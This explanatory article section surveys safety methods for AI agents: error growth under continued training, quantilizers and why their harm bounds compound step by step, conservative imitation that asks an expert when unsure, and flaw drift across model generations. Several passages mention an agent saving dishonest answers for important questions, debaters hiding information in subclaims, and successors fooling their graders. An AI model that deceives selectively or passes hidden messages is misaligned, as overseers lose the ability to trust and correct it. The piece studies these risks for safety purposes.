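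Continued training serves a similar purpose to DAgger, because the agent keeps learning from the situations it meets. This can hold the error rate steady, but the number of errors still grows with use. An agent that answers dishonestly once in 1,000 times will give about 1,000 dishonest answers in a million. The company may be able to tolerate this if each one wastes an hour of a researcher's time, but not if a single false result could lead to the release of a dangerous model, or if the agent saves its dishonest answers for the most important questions.

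The sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques. Feakins and colleagues criticize alignment safety cases more broadly, saying they rarely cover hazard management throughout a system's life in enough depth. This matters especially when training continues after release, because a case written at release soon describes an older model.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

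Another approach limits how far a system can depart from a policy that people trust, such as a model of what a careful human would do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer". It ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by how well they serve the system's goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q, with each action weighted by how likely the trusted policy is to take it.

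A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times as likely as the trusted policy to take any given action. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times the trusted policy's, as long as harm can't be negative. In general, the factor is 1/q. If the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Taylor shows that no other method serves the goal better under the same limit on harm.

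The guarantee can fail when a quantilizer chooses separately at every step. Each choice can multiply an action's probability by 1/q, so the probability of a sequence of H actions can rise by a factor of (1/q)ᴴ. Suppose a disaster happens only if the system takes a risky action six times in a row, and the trusted policy takes that action 10% of the time. The trusted policy then causes the disaster once in a million runs. If the risky action always ranks highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it every time and always causes the disaster.

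The growth is much slower if each action causes separate harm and doesn't affect later choices. The expected harm at each step is then at most 1/q times as high, and so is the total. The exponential factor applies when individually harmless actions are dangerous in combination. An agent that gains access to one more system at every step could be dangerous this way.

Developers could instead apply the quantilizer once, to complete runs. Choosing from the best 10% of the trusted policy's runs multiplies expected harm by at most 10, however long the runs are. But the system then has to predict how each run would go, so drift in its world model becomes a problem. To keep the same overall limit while choosing step by step over 100 steps, q would have to be about 0.977, so the system could discard only the worst 2.3% of actions at each step.

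A quantilizer can also multiply errors in the trusted policy by up to 1/q. If a model of a human gives a probability of one in a million to an action no human would take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take that action once in 10,000 times.

### Imitation that asks when it is unsure

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) avoid this multiplication by making an imitator underestimate the probability of every action. The imitator starts with a list of possible policies for the expert and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the expert act. At each step, it considers only the most probable policies. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of these policies gives that action. It uses the remaining probability to ask the expert to act instead.

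Suppose two candidate policies remain. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the other gives them 40% and 60%. The imitator takes each action 40% of the time and asks the expert 20% of the time. The imitator asks less often as the candidates' probabilities get closer.

If the expert's true policy is among the candidates, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the expert would. An action that the expert would never take therefore stays impossible, however long the run is. Other actions can become slightly more likely, because the expert may also choose them when asked. If the imitator asks with probability θ, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the expert. The three methods compare as follows over 100 steps:

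| Method | Largest possible increase in the probability of an event |
|---|---|
| Choosing from the best 10% of actions at every step | 10¹⁰⁰-fold |
| Choosing once from the best 10% of complete runs | 10-fold |
| Conservative imitation that asks at most 1% of the time at each step | 2.7-fold |

The last figure is 1.01¹⁰⁰, calculated on the assumption that neither the expert nor the environment reacts differently depending on who chose an action. Unlike a quantilizer, the imitator doesn't try to do better than the expert.

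Cohen and colleagues' proofs don't require the environment to reset, so they cover tasks such as managing a relationship with a client, which nobody can restart after a mistake. They prove that events that are very unlikely under the expert are also unlikely under the imitator, and that the imitator asks the expert for help less and less often. But the limits they prove are extremely weak. Suppose there are two possible actions, the imitator initially gives the true policy a probability of 50%, and its settings allow a 1% risk that the true policy drops out of the candidates at some point. The limit on asking would allow the imitator to ask at every step for 960 million steps. Over 100 steps, the limit on the probability of a bad event is below 100% only if the expert's probability of causing that event is less than about 10⁻⁹²⁰⁰.

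Reducing the risk of losing the true policy from 1% to one in a million would weaken the limit on asking by another factor of a trillion. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether better limits are possible.

Their simulation went much better than the proofs guarantee. An imitator with about half a million candidate policies described suitable restaurants for three travel clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the expert an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The true policy was always on the initial list, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings because a computer model will never match a person exactly. If the true policy isn't on the list, the candidates may all agree on an action that the expert would never take, and the imitator won't ask.

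### AI systems that help train their successors

Iterated amplification is one way to use an AI system to build the next one. A model can also write training examples for its successor, grade the successor's answers, or do research that shapes how the successor is trained. The agent in the debate-based safety case could affect later models through its research, because false results might mislead the people who train them.

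The damping recursion roughly describes how flaws accumulate over many generations. Suppose each generation adds a new flaw that affects 1% of its answers, and multiplies the share affected by inherited flaws by L. If L is 0.5, flaws never affect more than 2% of answers. If L is 1, they can affect up to 10% after ten generations, and if L is 1.5, the upper bound passes 100% in the tenth generation.

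One argument for drift is that a model is unlikely to correct a flaw it shares with its successor. A grader that mistakes confident answers for correct ones will reward confidence, and the successor may then make the same mistake more strongly when it grades the next model. Such errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel. The successor is also usually more capable than its grader, which breaks reliability amplification's assumption of equal abilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention another danger, that debaters could hide information in their subclaims. If developers trained models on those debates, the information could reach later models unnoticed.

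The main argument that errors can be corrected is that developers can return to the same human judgements and written aims in every generation instead of relying only on the previous model, much as a robot limits drift by taking a new observation. Proof checkers and tests that run a program also give the same result whichever model wrote the work. In prover–estimator debate, developers can use the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has worked, and they could discard a generation that falls short. That payoff depends on human judgement, so this check would miss errors that the judges share.

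L probably differs between kinds of flaw. It may be well below 1 for programming mistakes that cause a test to fail, and 1 or more for a subtle bias that the graders and human judges share. If so, most of the flaws left after many generations would be ones that the checks can't detect, so a falling rate of detected errors would be weak evidence that the models are improving overall.

Developers could estimate L for a given flaw by training it into a small model, using that model to help train a successor in the usual way, and measuring how much of the flaw remains. They would need to repeat the test over several generations and with successors more capable than the models that help train them, because a flaw that fades between two similar models may persist when the successor can fool the model grading it.
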